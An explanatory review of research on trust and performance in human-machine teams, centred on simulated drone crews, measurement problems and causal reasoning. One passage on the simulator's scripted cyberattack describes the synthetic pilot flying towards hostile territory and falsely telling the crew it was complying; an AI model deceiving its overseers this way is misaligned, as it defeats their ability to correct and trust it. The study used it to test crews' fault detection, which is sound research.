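# Does High Trust Always Go with High Performance in Human-Machine Teams?

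## What the question asks

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous agent who share a goal and whose roles depend on each other. One example is a drone crew of two people and a software pilot, in which no member can photograph a target alone. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot a height and speed for each target. The photographer works the camera, negotiates height and speed with the pilot, and reports whether the picture is good. The pilot is an autonomous agent because it makes its own decisions and flies the aircraft without either person directing every step.

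Researchers commonly hold that such teams do better when the people trust the machine. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) calls that trust a critical factor in a team's success. This could mean that, among a hundred drone crews, the more trusting ones tend to bring back more good photographs. It could also mean that every crew that trusts its pilot does well, or that a briefing that made the navigator more trusting would improve the next mission. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) simulated crews like this one and found that low performers trusted the agent less. They left open whether high trust always goes with high performance and which of the two causes the other.

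### Teams, trust and reliance

Many sources call a human-machine team a "human-autonomy team" or a "human-AI team". *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found no consistent term or definition. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a usable test from O'Neill and colleagues for what counts as a team. There must be at least one person and one agent, their roles must be interdependent, and the people must regard the agent as an independent entity with considerable power to decide for itself. *Collaborative human-AI trust* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) adds that the members must work together more than once and respond to each other over time.

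A drone crew counts as a human-machine team, but a person who switches an automatic controller on and off probably isn't part of one. This matters because much of the research on trust in machines concerns one operator supervising one automatic system. Kohn and colleagues distinguish that pairing from a team and cite evidence that the two differ, so applying a result about a pump controller to a drone crew requires some caution.

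*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." when that individual faces uncertainty and vulnerability. If the navigator knew for certain what the pilot would do, or lost nothing when it failed, the navigator would not need to trust it.

Lee and See drew on a model of trust between people at work, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) set out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. In that model trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and it depends partly on how the trusting person sees the other:

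- Ability is the other's skill in some specific domain.
- Benevolence is the other's wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any selfish profit.
- Integrity is the other's adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Trust can weaken when any of these seems to be lacking. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works can still damage a career. People also differ in how readily they trust in general, which matters most before they have any evidence about the other party.

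Benevolence and integrity are hard to apply to software, so Lee and See use machine counterparts. Ability becomes performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), integrity becomes process (how well its way of working suits the situation), and benevolence becomes purpose (what its designers built it for). Performance here means the machine's own record, while team performance is the measured result of the whole team's work. Mayer and colleagues also insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" A navigator might trust the pilot to hold a heading but not to make sense of a garbled message.

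A person relies on a machine by accepting its output, delegating to it, or not stepping in. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish the attitude of trust from acting on it in relationships between people, where only the action carries risk. In their model, a person acts when trust exceeds the perceived risk, so the same level of trust can lead to reliance on a quiet mission but not on a dangerous one. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so people's behaviour can differ from the trust they report.

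### High trust and warranted trust

Capability is how well the machine does the task, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Calibrated trust matches that capability in the situation at hand. Overtrust is higher than the capability warrants, and undertrust is lower (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust"). As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For undertrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the possible benefits. Undertrust can also waste time. The University of Michigan's project *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* notes that people who supervise a machine too closely neglect their other work.

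Trust can match a machine's long-run record and still be wrong at a given moment. A navigator who is right that the machine pilot is generally reliable overtrusts it during the ten minutes when a fault is steering it towards forbidden territory. Lee and See would say her trust has low temporal specificity, meaning it responds only to long-term changes in the pilot's capability.

So a researcher can learn little from a high trust rating until she knows what the machine can do. Depending on the machine's capability, a pilot's rating of four out of five may reflect calibrated trust or overtrust. She also can't infer that capability from the rating. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), people's trust depends on the machine's accuracy but also, disproportionately, on whether it agrees with their own judgment, especially where they feel confident.

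It also matters who or what is trusted. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on these teams, asks researchers to state in every study whether they mean trust in the machine, in human teammates, in the mixed team or in the organisation behind it. In the drone crew, each of the two people can trust the pilot and the other person, which makes four relationships. Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, would add the agent's estimates of its teammates, such as whether a nurse is still fit to work after a night shift. Team trust is the pattern across all the members, and an average can hide it. If the navigator rates the pilot five and the photographer rates it one, the mean is three, the same as if both had rated it three.

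### Three claims

"Trust goes with performance" can stand for an average claim, a universal claim or a causal claim.

The average claim is that teams with more trust tend to perform better, meaning that trust and performance are positively correlated across some population of teams. A single team with high trust and poor performance doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require a representative sample of many teams from that population in which trust and performance are unrelated or negatively correlated.

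The universal claim is that the link holds in every team and every task. One sound counterexample would refute it, but would not refute the claim that the link holds on average. A trusting crew that scores badly on one mission is weak evidence, because it may have had bad luck. A more convincing counterexample is a kind of team and task in which high trust repeatedly accompanies poor results, with trust and results measured separately and about the same work. The universal claim covers only teams with high trust, so a crew that distrusts its pilot and scores well is not an exception, although such crews do weaken the correlation.

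The causal claim is that the same team would perform better with more trust than with less. The direct test is to raise people's trust, keep the machine, the task and the people the same, and measure performance. If raising trust doesn't improve performance, the claim is false for that setting.

A correlation between trust and performance cannot settle whether one causes the other. Something else may produce a positive correlation, and trust may have a real effect even when the correlation is zero. For example, if commanders gave the hardest missions to the most trusting crews, trust could help every one of those crews, but the harder missions could lower their scores enough to cancel out the gain.

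Writers easily confuse these claims. McNeese and colleagues call for research on the causal direction, but in the same paper they write that low trust "causes team performance issues".

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that trust should be sufficient for the task, because missions suffer when it falls below that level. If this is right, more trust might help a team below the threshold and do nothing for a team above it. A causal claim about trust and performance should therefore state the starting level of trust.

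### Four explanations of a correlation

Suppose drone crews that trust their machines do perform better on average, and not by chance. Several causal links could explain this. The machine's capability affects team performance directly, since a better automated pilot flies better whether or not the crew trusts it. Capability also affects trust, because people see what the machine does. Trust affects how much the crew relies on the machine, reliance affects team performance, and performance in turn affects trust. Depending on which of these links are present, the correlation has one of four explanations.

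| Explanation | How it would work in the drone crew | If someone raised trust and changed nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust causes performance | The navigator stops rechecking the pilot's course and plans the next leg sooner | Performance would rise |
| Performance causes trust | The crew sees a good score and gives the pilot credit | Performance would not change |
| Both | Trust leads to reliance, reliance to better results, and better results to more trust | Performance would rise, and trust might then rise further |
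| Common cause | A capable pilot gets the aircraft to its targets and also earns trust | Performance would not change |

Both older models include the feedback. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a good or bad outcome changes how the trusting person sees the other's ability, benevolence and integrity, which changes trust at the next encounter. Lee and See describe a closed loop that can magnify small differences. For example, an operator who starts out slightly more trusting than another switches the machine on, sees it work, and trusts it more. The other stays with manual control, learns little about the machine, and may come to trust it less. The two end up differing widely in both trust and reliance, even though the machine was the same.

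Trust and performance can be strongly correlated even if trust has no effect on performance, because a third factor can affect both. For example, if ten crews have an excellent pilot and ten have a poor one, those with the excellent pilot might rate their trust at about four and take about 50 good photographs, while those with the poor pilot rate it at about two and take about 30. Trust would predict the number of good photographs very well across all twenty crews, but it might predict nothing within each group of ten. In that case, persuading the crews with the poor pilot to trust it more would not increase the number of good photographs they take.

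Capability is the obvious common cause, but an easy mission or a light workload could also raise both trust and performance. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) combines several of these links in one computer model, where a robot's successes and failures change people's trust, trust changes their willingness to work with the robot, and workload adds stress that lowers human performance. In such a team, more than one explanation holds at once, and the useful question is how much each contributes.

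### Measuring trust and team performance

Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they have to measure something else in its place. Kohn and colleagues sort these measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. Most studies use questionnaires, which ask people how far they agree with statements such as that they would give the agent a critical task even if they could not monitor it. Mayer and colleagues recommend a survey or similar measure for trust itself, because being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. However, Kohn and colleagues note that trust shifts during an interaction, so occasional ratings are poorly suited to measuring it. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), many questionnaires also mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act.

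Behavioural measures record what people do. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) lists choosing between manual and automatic operation, choosing a level of automation, and accepting advice. These measures are practical outside the laboratory, but strictly speaking they measure reliance rather than trust. Two navigators may accept the same course from the pilot, one because she is confident in it and the other because she has no time to check.

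Some behavioural measures of trust include performance itself, so they can't show whether the two are linked. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) lists team performance as a behavioural indicator of trust, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes joint performance. Trust measured this way would correlate with performance because performance would be part of both measures.

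Team performance can also be measured in several ways. One measure is an overall score, which for the drone crew might combine missed targets, time spent in alarm states and good photographs per minute. Another is speed, such as the time a crew needs at each target. A third is failure recovery, meaning whether the team overcomes, within the time allowed, a fault that the experimenters introduced. Two of the crews that McNeese and colleagues tested scored high but overcame few failures, so whether such a crew counts as a high performer depends on the measure.

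"High" performance also needs a standard of comparison. Most comparisons are between teams, but a team can outperform every other team and still do worse than its best member would alone. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* reports that teams of people and AI routinely do worse than their best member would alone.

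## The drone-crew studies that raised the question

McNeese and colleagues ran their drone crews in a simulator modelled on the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator. They tested 22 crews, each with two students and a pilot. Several later papers reanalyse data from the same 44 students, so the papers' results do not independently confirm one another.

### The simulated mission

The navigator and the photographer sat in one room with a partition between them, and the pilot sat in another room. The crew communicated only by text chat. The experimenters told both participants that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but the pilot was actually a trained experimenter, who flew the aircraft and typed the messages. An experiment in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine is called a Wizard of Oz study. The experimenter followed a script and kept to a small vocabulary, like that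 of a real software pilot in an earlier experiment. Participants had sheets of phrases the pilot could understand, and the photographer also had a folder of good and bad pictures to compare each photograph with.

Crews flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, usually with about a dozen targets each. They flew four in one session of roughly seven hours and six in another, a week or two later. The first mission had no faults. From the second on, the experimenters introduced two faults per mission at targets chosen beforehand, and they saved a cyberattack for the end.

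| Fault | What went wrong | What the crew had to do | When it happened | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | A display failed, so a member lacked correct details of the target | Exchange the details by chat and get a good photograph within about 400 seconds | Once in each of missions 2 to 10 | 65% |
| Autonomy failure | The pilot misunderstood a message, gave wrong information or failed to anticipate what the crew needed | Keep sending the pilot the correct information | Once in each of missions 2 to 10 | 64% |
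| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Report it to an intelligence officer by chat | Once, in the last ten minutes of mission 10 | 41% |

During training, the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigator and explained what to do if the aircraft headed for it. Most crews still failed to stop the attack. Cohen, Demir and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe how the pilot could ask the crew for the next target while already turning towards hostile territory, then falsely report that it was complying when the crew corrected it, and fly on.

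This design mostly rules out the machine's capability as a common cause of trust and performance, since every crew's pilot followed the same script and had faults at the same scheduled targets. But the pilot responded to what the crew sent it, so a crew that wrote clear and timely messages probably saw its pilot perform better than a crew whose messages were unclear or late. The crew's own skill could then have raised both its score and its trust.

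### Low, medium and high performers

Each participant filled in a 25-item questionnaire after the fourth mission and again after the tenth, answering each item on a scale from 1 to 5. McNeese and colleagues had adapted it from Mayer and colleagues' work on trust between people. Several questions came in two versions, one about the pilot and one about the other human.

The researchers left out the two crews that had scored well but overcome few faults, then sorted the rest by performance so that they could compare trust across levels. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of groups so that each case is close to its group's average. They sorted the crews on average mission score, efficiency at targets (how quickly a crew got a good photograph once inside the target zone) and number of faults overcome. They chose three groups because a fourth would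 hardly have improved the fit. The published means and standard errors are consistent with groups of four low, ten medium and six high performers.

Averaged over all 25 items, trust did not differ detectably between the groups. If the groups were really alike, differences at least this large would occur about 72% of the time (p = 0.715). But the groups seemed to differ more on some items than on others (p = 0.002 for the interaction between item and group), so McNeese and colleagues compared them item by item and found significant differences on six.

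| Statement, shortened | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would tell the pilot about my mistakes, even if I couldn't monitor it | 3.31 | 4.35 | 3.79 |
| I would tell the other person about my mistakes | 3.50 | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| I would speak freely to the other person about a problem I had partly caused | 3.81 | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| I would share an unpopular opinion with the other person | 3.25 | 4.05 | 3.83 |
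| I wish I could keep an eye on the other person | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| I would not let the other person influence things that matter to me | 3.50 | 2.88 | 2.58 |

Only the top row concerns the machine. In the other five rows participants rated each other, and in the last two a higher number means less trust. The study people cite for a link between performance and trust in an autonomous agent therefore found more differences in the humans' trust in each other than in their trust in the agent.

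On the pilot item, medium performers gave the highest trust rating, low performers gave the lowest, and high performers fell in between, so the ratings don't rise steadily with performance. The gap of 1.04 points between low and medium performers is statistically significant, but high performers don't differ significantly from either group. Going by the published standard errors, high performers were about one standard error above the low group and 1.4 below the medium group. Gaps of that size easily arise by chance, so the ratings don't establish that trust peaks among medium performers. McNeese and colleagues conclude that low performers trusted the agent less than both medium and high performers, but the item supports only the difference between low and medium performers.

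The item is also an odd basis for a claim about trust in a pilot. It concerns whether someone would admit mistakes, and members of a failing crew may have more mistakes to admit, or more reason to keep quiet about them. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns more broadly that existing trust surveys, which researchers developed for human or automation settings, may not capture what is specific to human-machine teams.

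### How far the comparison can be trusted

The low group had four crews of two people, and each person filled out two questionnaires, so its average rating of 3.31 comes from only 16 answers. If both members of one crew had answered one point higher each time, the average would have been 3.56, and the result might well not have been significant.

The number of comparisons also weakens the evidence. Twenty-five items and three pairs of groups give 75 comparisons, and McNeese and colleagues used a test that doesn't adjust for that number. If the groups didn't differ at all, about four of the 75 comparisons would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Six items showed differences, which is somewhat more than that, so the questionnaire as a whole may have detected a real difference. We can be much less confident about any one item. The standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.03 for the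 pilot item, which is about what a false positive among 75 comparisons would look like.

The interaction that justified the search is probably also weaker than it looks. The p-value of 0.002 assumes that the difference between two items varies across crews by the same amount for every pair of items. That is unlikely to hold for 25 assorted questions, and the published degrees of freedom show no correction for it. The most conservative standard correction would raise the p-value to about 0.2, and a realistic figure lies somewhere between the two.

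The paper also has contradictory descriptions of the rating scale, which could reverse the result. In the description of the questionnaire, 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree", but in the results the scale runs the other way. If 1 meant agreement, low performers were the most willing to confess to the pilot, and trust in it rose during the study.

The answers themselves make that reading implausible. Participants gave an average of 2.30 to letting the pilot take complete control of their task, while every group averaged above 3.8 on speaking freely to the other person about a problem. People are much more likely to refuse to hand their job to a faulty pilot and be frank with a teammate than to do the reverse. So 5 almost certainly meant agreement, but anyone reusing these numbers should know that the scale's direction is inferred from the answers.

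Leaving out two crews matters because they were 9% of the sample and did well on one kind of performance but not the other. A crew that photographs targets smoothly but misses the pilot's faults could be trusting the pilot too much, which would make it a possible counterexample to the claim that high trust always goes with high performance. Or its members may have distrusted the pilot and been slow. McNeese and colleagues report no trust ratings for these two crews, so there's no way to tell.

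Grouping the crews also discards information. It treats a crew just below a boundary as entirely different from one just above it, and it ignores differences within each group. Plotting every crew's trust against its score would have tested the claim about averages more directly and used all 22 crews.

None of this shows whether trust affected performance or performance affected trust, and the main difficulty in telling is timing. The researchers formed the groups by performance over all ten missions, but participants rated their trust after the fourth and the tenth, so performance came before the final rating. According to *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021), the experimenters also showed participants their team and individual scores immediately after each mission, next to the averages of earlier crews.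 Everyone had therefore seen scores from at least four missions before first rating the pilot, and a run of below-average scores could have lowered trust.

McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave open "whether low levels of trust lead to lower performance" or whether teams that were going to do badly anyway also end up with less trust. Given how the study ran, either could be true, or clumsy communication could have caused both the low scores and the low trust.

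### Trust and recovery from the pilot's faults

Overall scores reflect many things that have little to do with the pilot, such as how well the photographer handles the camera. Recovery from an autonomy failure is a more direct test because it depends on noticing the pilot's error and correcting it in time. Demir and colleagues went back to the same 22 crews to ask whether trust was related to recovery.

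The researchers first used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, to reduce the 25 items to a few underlying scores. They kept two factors: trust in the pilot, and willingness to be vulnerable with one's teammates, which they treated as trust in the other human. Together these accounted for about a third of the variation in the answers, leaving about two-thirds unexplained.

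They then used the factors to predict the proportion of faults that a crew overcame in each session. For autonomy failures, a model with trust in the pilot and its square accounted for 12% of the variation in recovery (R² = 0.12). The squared term, which allows the relation to curve, had the strongest statistical support. Demir and colleagues report that moderate trust in the pilot went with better recovery, which they take to support the view that people should trust an agent neither too much nor too little.

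For automation failures, trust in the pilot dropped out of the model, and trust in the other human accounted for only 3% of the variation (p = 0.12). The contrast is reasonable because when a display fails, the pilot is still working normally and can help replace the missing information, so doubting the pilot has no obvious use.

The curve for autonomy failures is the most interesting result from these crews, but the evidence for it is thin. The model's degrees of freedom imply that it had four predictors, so trust in the pilot and its square may account for less than the full 12%. The analysis also treated 84 observations as independent, although they came from only 22 crews. Each crew contributed two sessions, and its navigator and photographer shared one recovery record per session, so the same record could appear twice. With 44 observations, one per crew and session, the same R² would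 not be statistically significant. Recovery was also measured coarsely, because the first session had only three autonomy failures and therefore only four possible scores.

Another problem with reading "moderate" as "calibrated" is that factor scores average zero by construction. A moderate score means that someone trusted the pilot about as much as the other participants did, and they could all have trusted it too much or too little.

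Even if the curve is real, trust may have affected recovery, or recovery may have affected trust. People with very high trust may have failed to check the pilot, while people with very low trust may have stopped working with it properly, so both recovered less often. But participants rated their trust at the end of each session, after the faults, so their ratings may instead reflect how the session went. Crews that never noticed the faults would have recovered from few of them and had no reason to lose trust. Crews that noticed the faults but failed to correct the pilot would have ended up with very little trust in it, and crews that noticed and succeeded would have ended up somewhere in the middle. This would produce the same curve even if trust had no effect on recovery.

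The crews' messages support the idea that having to correct the pilot lowered trust in it. Demir and colleagues recorded whether each member sent a message in each minute of every mission. They compared each minute with the others and measured how often all three members repeated their earlier state, whether messaging or silent. They interpret this recurrence rate as the strength of the coupling between the members. With their other measures of communication held constant, crews with a higher rate trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer of its faults.

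Demir and colleagues attribute the split to what recovery required. When the pilot failed, the humans had to keep sending it the right information, even though it often gave little useful response. Crews that did so overcame the fault and learned that their pilot could be unreliable. This explanation was made after the fact, and the correlations are also weakened by treating related observations as independent. Still, the measures of communication accounted for 28% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures, more than twice as much as the model based on the trust crew members reported.

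### Trust fell as the missions went on

McNeese and colleagues report that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth. They don't say which items make up these figures, but even the lower one is well above the 2.67 that participants gave for trusting the pilot with a critical task they could not monitor. It seems that many participants trusted the pilot in general but would not have trusted it with anything important.

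The evidence for some decline in trust is fairly consistent across the analyses, though none of them is independent of the others. In the 2019 paper, the overall change between sessions just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051), while the fall in trust in the pilot is significant. Demir and colleagues also found a fall in their factor for trust in the pilot (p = 0.033), while their factor for trust in the other human stayed level. Cohen and colleagues analyzed responses to the single statement "I trusted the synthetic pilot" and found the decline among photographers (p = 0.048), who started out more trusting than navigators and ended at about the same level. They suggest that photographers had more to do with the pilot and so learned more about it. Demir and colleagues found no difference between the roles, so that explanation needs to be tested in a new sample.

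The cause of the decline is less clear. The pilot's faults are the most obvious explanation, since participants met three autonomy failures before the first questionnaire and six more before the second. The cyberattack came in the last ten minutes of the final mission and the questionnaire followed soon afterwards, so some participants rated the pilot very shortly after it had given them false information about where it was going. But no crew flew all ten missions without faults, so the decline can't be compared with a fault-free baseline. Fatigue or boredom after seven hours of missions might also have contributed, as might fading novelty.

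According to Cohen and colleagues, crews got better at overcoming automation failures (faults in the displays) as the missions went on, and worse at overcoming autonomy failures (faults in the pilot itself). Trust in the pilot also fell, so trust and performance moved together for autonomy failures but not for automation failures.

*Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the 2019 study, repeats its main findings and adds that trust may evolve over time regardless of how well a team performs. Consistent with this, the fall in trust in the 2019 analysis did not differ detectably between low, medium and high performers (p = 0.526). But with only four low-performing crews, a sizeable difference could easily have gone unnoticed, so the result doesn't show that performance makes no difference.

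Good crews may have lost *more* trust, but the evidence is weak. In the 2019 paper, high performers enjoyed working with the pilot less in the second session (a fall from 3.19 to 2.55) and felt less as though they were talking to a real person (from 2.76 to 2.34). However, changes on particular items did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.587), and disliking a pilot isn't the same as distrusting it.

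Demir and colleagues make a stronger version of the claim in their summary of earlier work in the simulator. They report that trust in the agent and reliance on it stayed roughly constant in low-performing teams and fell in high-performing ones. They attribute this finding to Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. If the finding held up, it would count against the expectation that the best crews end up trusting their machine the most. It would make sense if good crews were the ones that noticed the faults.

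It would be unwise to rely on the 2018 paper by Grimm and colleagues for conclusions about trust, because its abstract describes an exploratory comparison of one high-performing crew with one low-performing crew and doesn't mention trust. The high-performing crew communicated more effectively and more flexibly during all three types of failure. Demir and colleagues illustrate such a contrast with two crews in the final mission. In the more successful crew, every member communicated often during each fault, and the crew overcame all three. In the other, the navigator took no part during the autonomy failure, and during the cyberattack the photographer either missed what the others needed or didn't realise that anything was wrong. That crew recovered only from the display fault. The comparison illustrates how noticing a fault leads to recovery, but two crews are too few to show how trust usually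 changes in good and bad teams.

### Later work with the simulator

Two questionnaires in ten missions are too few to show whether trust changed before or after performance. Some later studies therefore looked for signs of trust in what crews do from moment to moment. Cohen and colleagues counted crew messages that treated the pilot as a person (saying "please" or calling it "he") and messages that treated it as an object (calling it "it"). Personal language declined between some of the earlier and later missions, then rose sharply in the mission with the cyberattack. However, the overall tests for change across missions were not significant, so personal language is at best a candidate measure of trust.

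*Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) tested another candidate with new crews, some of which flew with a real software pilot. The researchers measured how unpredictably different parts of the system were changing, from the aircraft's turns and alarms to each member's use of the controls, and used this to predict trust. An initial model with 11 predictors appeared to account for about 91% of the variation. But the data came from only 20 teams, and many of the predictors overlapped. After the researchers merged the predictors into three, the model accounted for 25% and was no longer significant (p = 0.191).

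Other researchers have begun to intervene rather than only observe. Johnson, Demir and colleagues, in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied whether different training changes how crews communicate and how well their trust matches the pilot's abilities. Zhou, Yin and colleagues, in *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, set out to measure trust in real time, using objective variables that change when experimenters deliberately encourage trust or distrust. Such a measure could show whether a crew loses trust before or after it starts missing targets, which the data from the original 22 crews could not show.

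## How performance changes trust

Researchers have studied how trust changes after each success or fault by asking people to rate their trust after every trial. Most of these studies involve one person supervising one or more machines rather than a team.

Some of the earliest work used a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes a time-series model by Lee and Moray (1992) in which trust depends on its previous level, how well the task went, and whether the automation failed. The model includes task results and machine failures separately, which matters because an operator can still get a good result by rescuing a batch after the controller fails. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a fault affected operators' trust over several trials, whether the fault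 was brief or lasting.

### A model with two counts

Guo and Yang's own model is simple enough to work through by hand. It puts trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps two running totals, α for good experiences with the machine and β for bad ones. Their starting values stand for what the person expected beforehand. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to β. The predicted trust is the good share of the total:

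trust = α / (α + β)

The model treats trust as a random quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. As the totals grow, the distribution narrows and each new outcome moves the average less.

Suppose a navigator starts with α = 3 and β = 2, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 2. These numbers are invented for illustration. Over ten outcomes, eight of them successes, her trust would move like this:

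| Outcome | α | β | Trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0.600 | |
| 1. Success | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | +0.067 |
| 2. Success | 5 | 2 | 0.714 | +0.048 |
| 3. Success | 6 | 2 | 0.750 | +0.036 |
| 4. Failure | 6 | 4 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| 5. Success | 7 | 4 | 0.636 | +0.036 |
| 6. Success | 8 | 4 | 0.667 | +0.030 |
| 7. Success | 9 | 4 | 0.692 | +0.026 |
| 8. Failure | 9 | 6 | 0.600 | −0.092 |
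| 9. Success | 10 | 6 | 0.625 | +0.025 |
| 10. Success | 11 | 6 | 0.647 | +0.022 |

In this example, one failure wipes out the gains from three successes. The heavier weight on failures explains much of this, but not all. Even if a failure added only 1, as a success does, a failure on the fourth outcome would have lowered trust by 0.083, while a success would have raised it by only 0.028, because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. For the same reason, a person who starts with very little trust can respond more to a success than to a failure, even if she gives failures double weight. So a researcher who sees trust fall faster than it rises can't conclude from that alone that people weigh failures more heavily.

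The second failure reduces trust less than the first because the navigator has more experience by then. This fits a finding by Nesset and colleagues, cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), that trust in a robot drops most sharply after the first failure.

The weights also determine where trust ends up. If the machine keeps succeeding 80% of the time, this navigator's trust will settle at 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.67. With equal weights it would settle at 0.80. If we read trust as her estimate of the success rate, she will undertrust the machine permanently, however long she watches it. (If failures cost much more than successes gain, the extra caution might still serve her well.)

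Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, each of whom steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones also tried to detect the threats, with 70, 80 or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072. Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101, but Guo and Yang tested a reduced version that used only the machine's record, not the full original. For most people, the model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes.

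The model did not fit everyone. Some people's ratings swung far more than it predicted, and four people almost always reported very low trust, regardless of how well the drones performed.

Another weakness is that the order of outcomes does not affect the final figure. The navigator would end at 0.647 whether her pilot's two failures came at the start or the end. After 100 outcomes with the same success rate, ten failures in a row would lower her trust only from 0.66 to 0.57, though most people would suspect by then that something had broken. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability stays constant, which is not true of a pilot that develops a fault mid-mission.

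Things other than outcomes also affect people's trust. In a study of construction tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's failure to deliver material lowered average trust by 19.5 points, to below its starting level. The robot then showed a sad face and apologised, and trust recovered 44% of the loss, although the robot's performance had not yet improved. The two-count model cannot account for this recovery because it does not include apologies.

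The model can more easily explain a steady rise in trust. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, even though its error rate stayed the same. The model predicts this for anyone who starts out more sceptical than the robot's record warrants, so the rise may still be a response to performance.

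### Capability raises both trust and results

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested in a single experiment how a machine's capability affects both trust and performance. They asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it drive itself, so the arrangement was closer to supervision than to teamwork. The mission failed if the robot drove into a crater. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a good robot, which always followed its planned policy, or a poor one, which made a random move instead half the time.

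People with the good robot failed significantly less often. They also trusted it more, by about one standard deviation on questions about its reliability and slightly more on questions about its capability. The tests of trust treated more than 1,100 observations from 155 people as independent, so the published p-values are too small, but gaps this large are still unlikely to be due to chance.

In published studies, robot quality correlates at about 0.45 with trust and 0.35 with mission outcome. Even if trust had no effect on outcome, robot quality alone could produce a correlation of roughly 0.16 between trust and outcome, the product of those two figures. The correlation would be larger if the robots varied more in quality.

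In other studies, too, the machine's performance is closely tied to trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which the correlation is 0.60, the highest for any of the factors it lists. (The paper gives the size of that meta-analysis as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.)

Conlon and colleagues also found that results could improve without a clear rise in trust. Before some missions, the robot displayed a sentence stating its confidence in reaching the goal. For some participants, this confidence was based on 100 simulated runs of that mission. Failures were significantly rarer with these simulation-based reports than with no report, but the slight rise in trust was not significant (p = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). Part of the improvement may have come from people abandoning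 more missions when they saw a report, since an abandoned mission did not count as a failure.

### Knowing the score

People's ratings of a machine may depend on their team's score, even when much of that score has little to do with the machine. Staw (1974), in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, raised a general version of this problem for research that surveys an organisation once and correlates the answers with its results. Members who know that their group performed well may infer that it must have been cohesive, though such studies are usually read as showing that cohesive groups perform well.

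*The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (McElroy, 1979) describes an experiment that Staw published in 1975. Students worked in groups for 30 minutes on a financial puzzle. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and the others that they had done badly. The groups told they had done well had not performed significantly better, but their members described themselves, their teammates and the group as a whole more favourably.

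Since the good news was given out at random, the news itself must have changed the descriptions. If trust ratings work the same way, crews that see a high score will report more trust in the pilot than crews that see a low one, even if every pilot is identical and trust has no effect on anyone's work. The drone crews saw their scores after every mission, before they filled in either questionnaire. False feedback could also help test whether trust affects performance or performance affects trust in human-machine teams, since it changes what people believe about their performance without changing the performance.

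Staw's result may not apply to drone crews. McElroy points out that the groups existed for only half an hour, so the members had little besides the score to judge by, and that Staw measured some characteristics with a single question. The members were also rating other people, not a machine.

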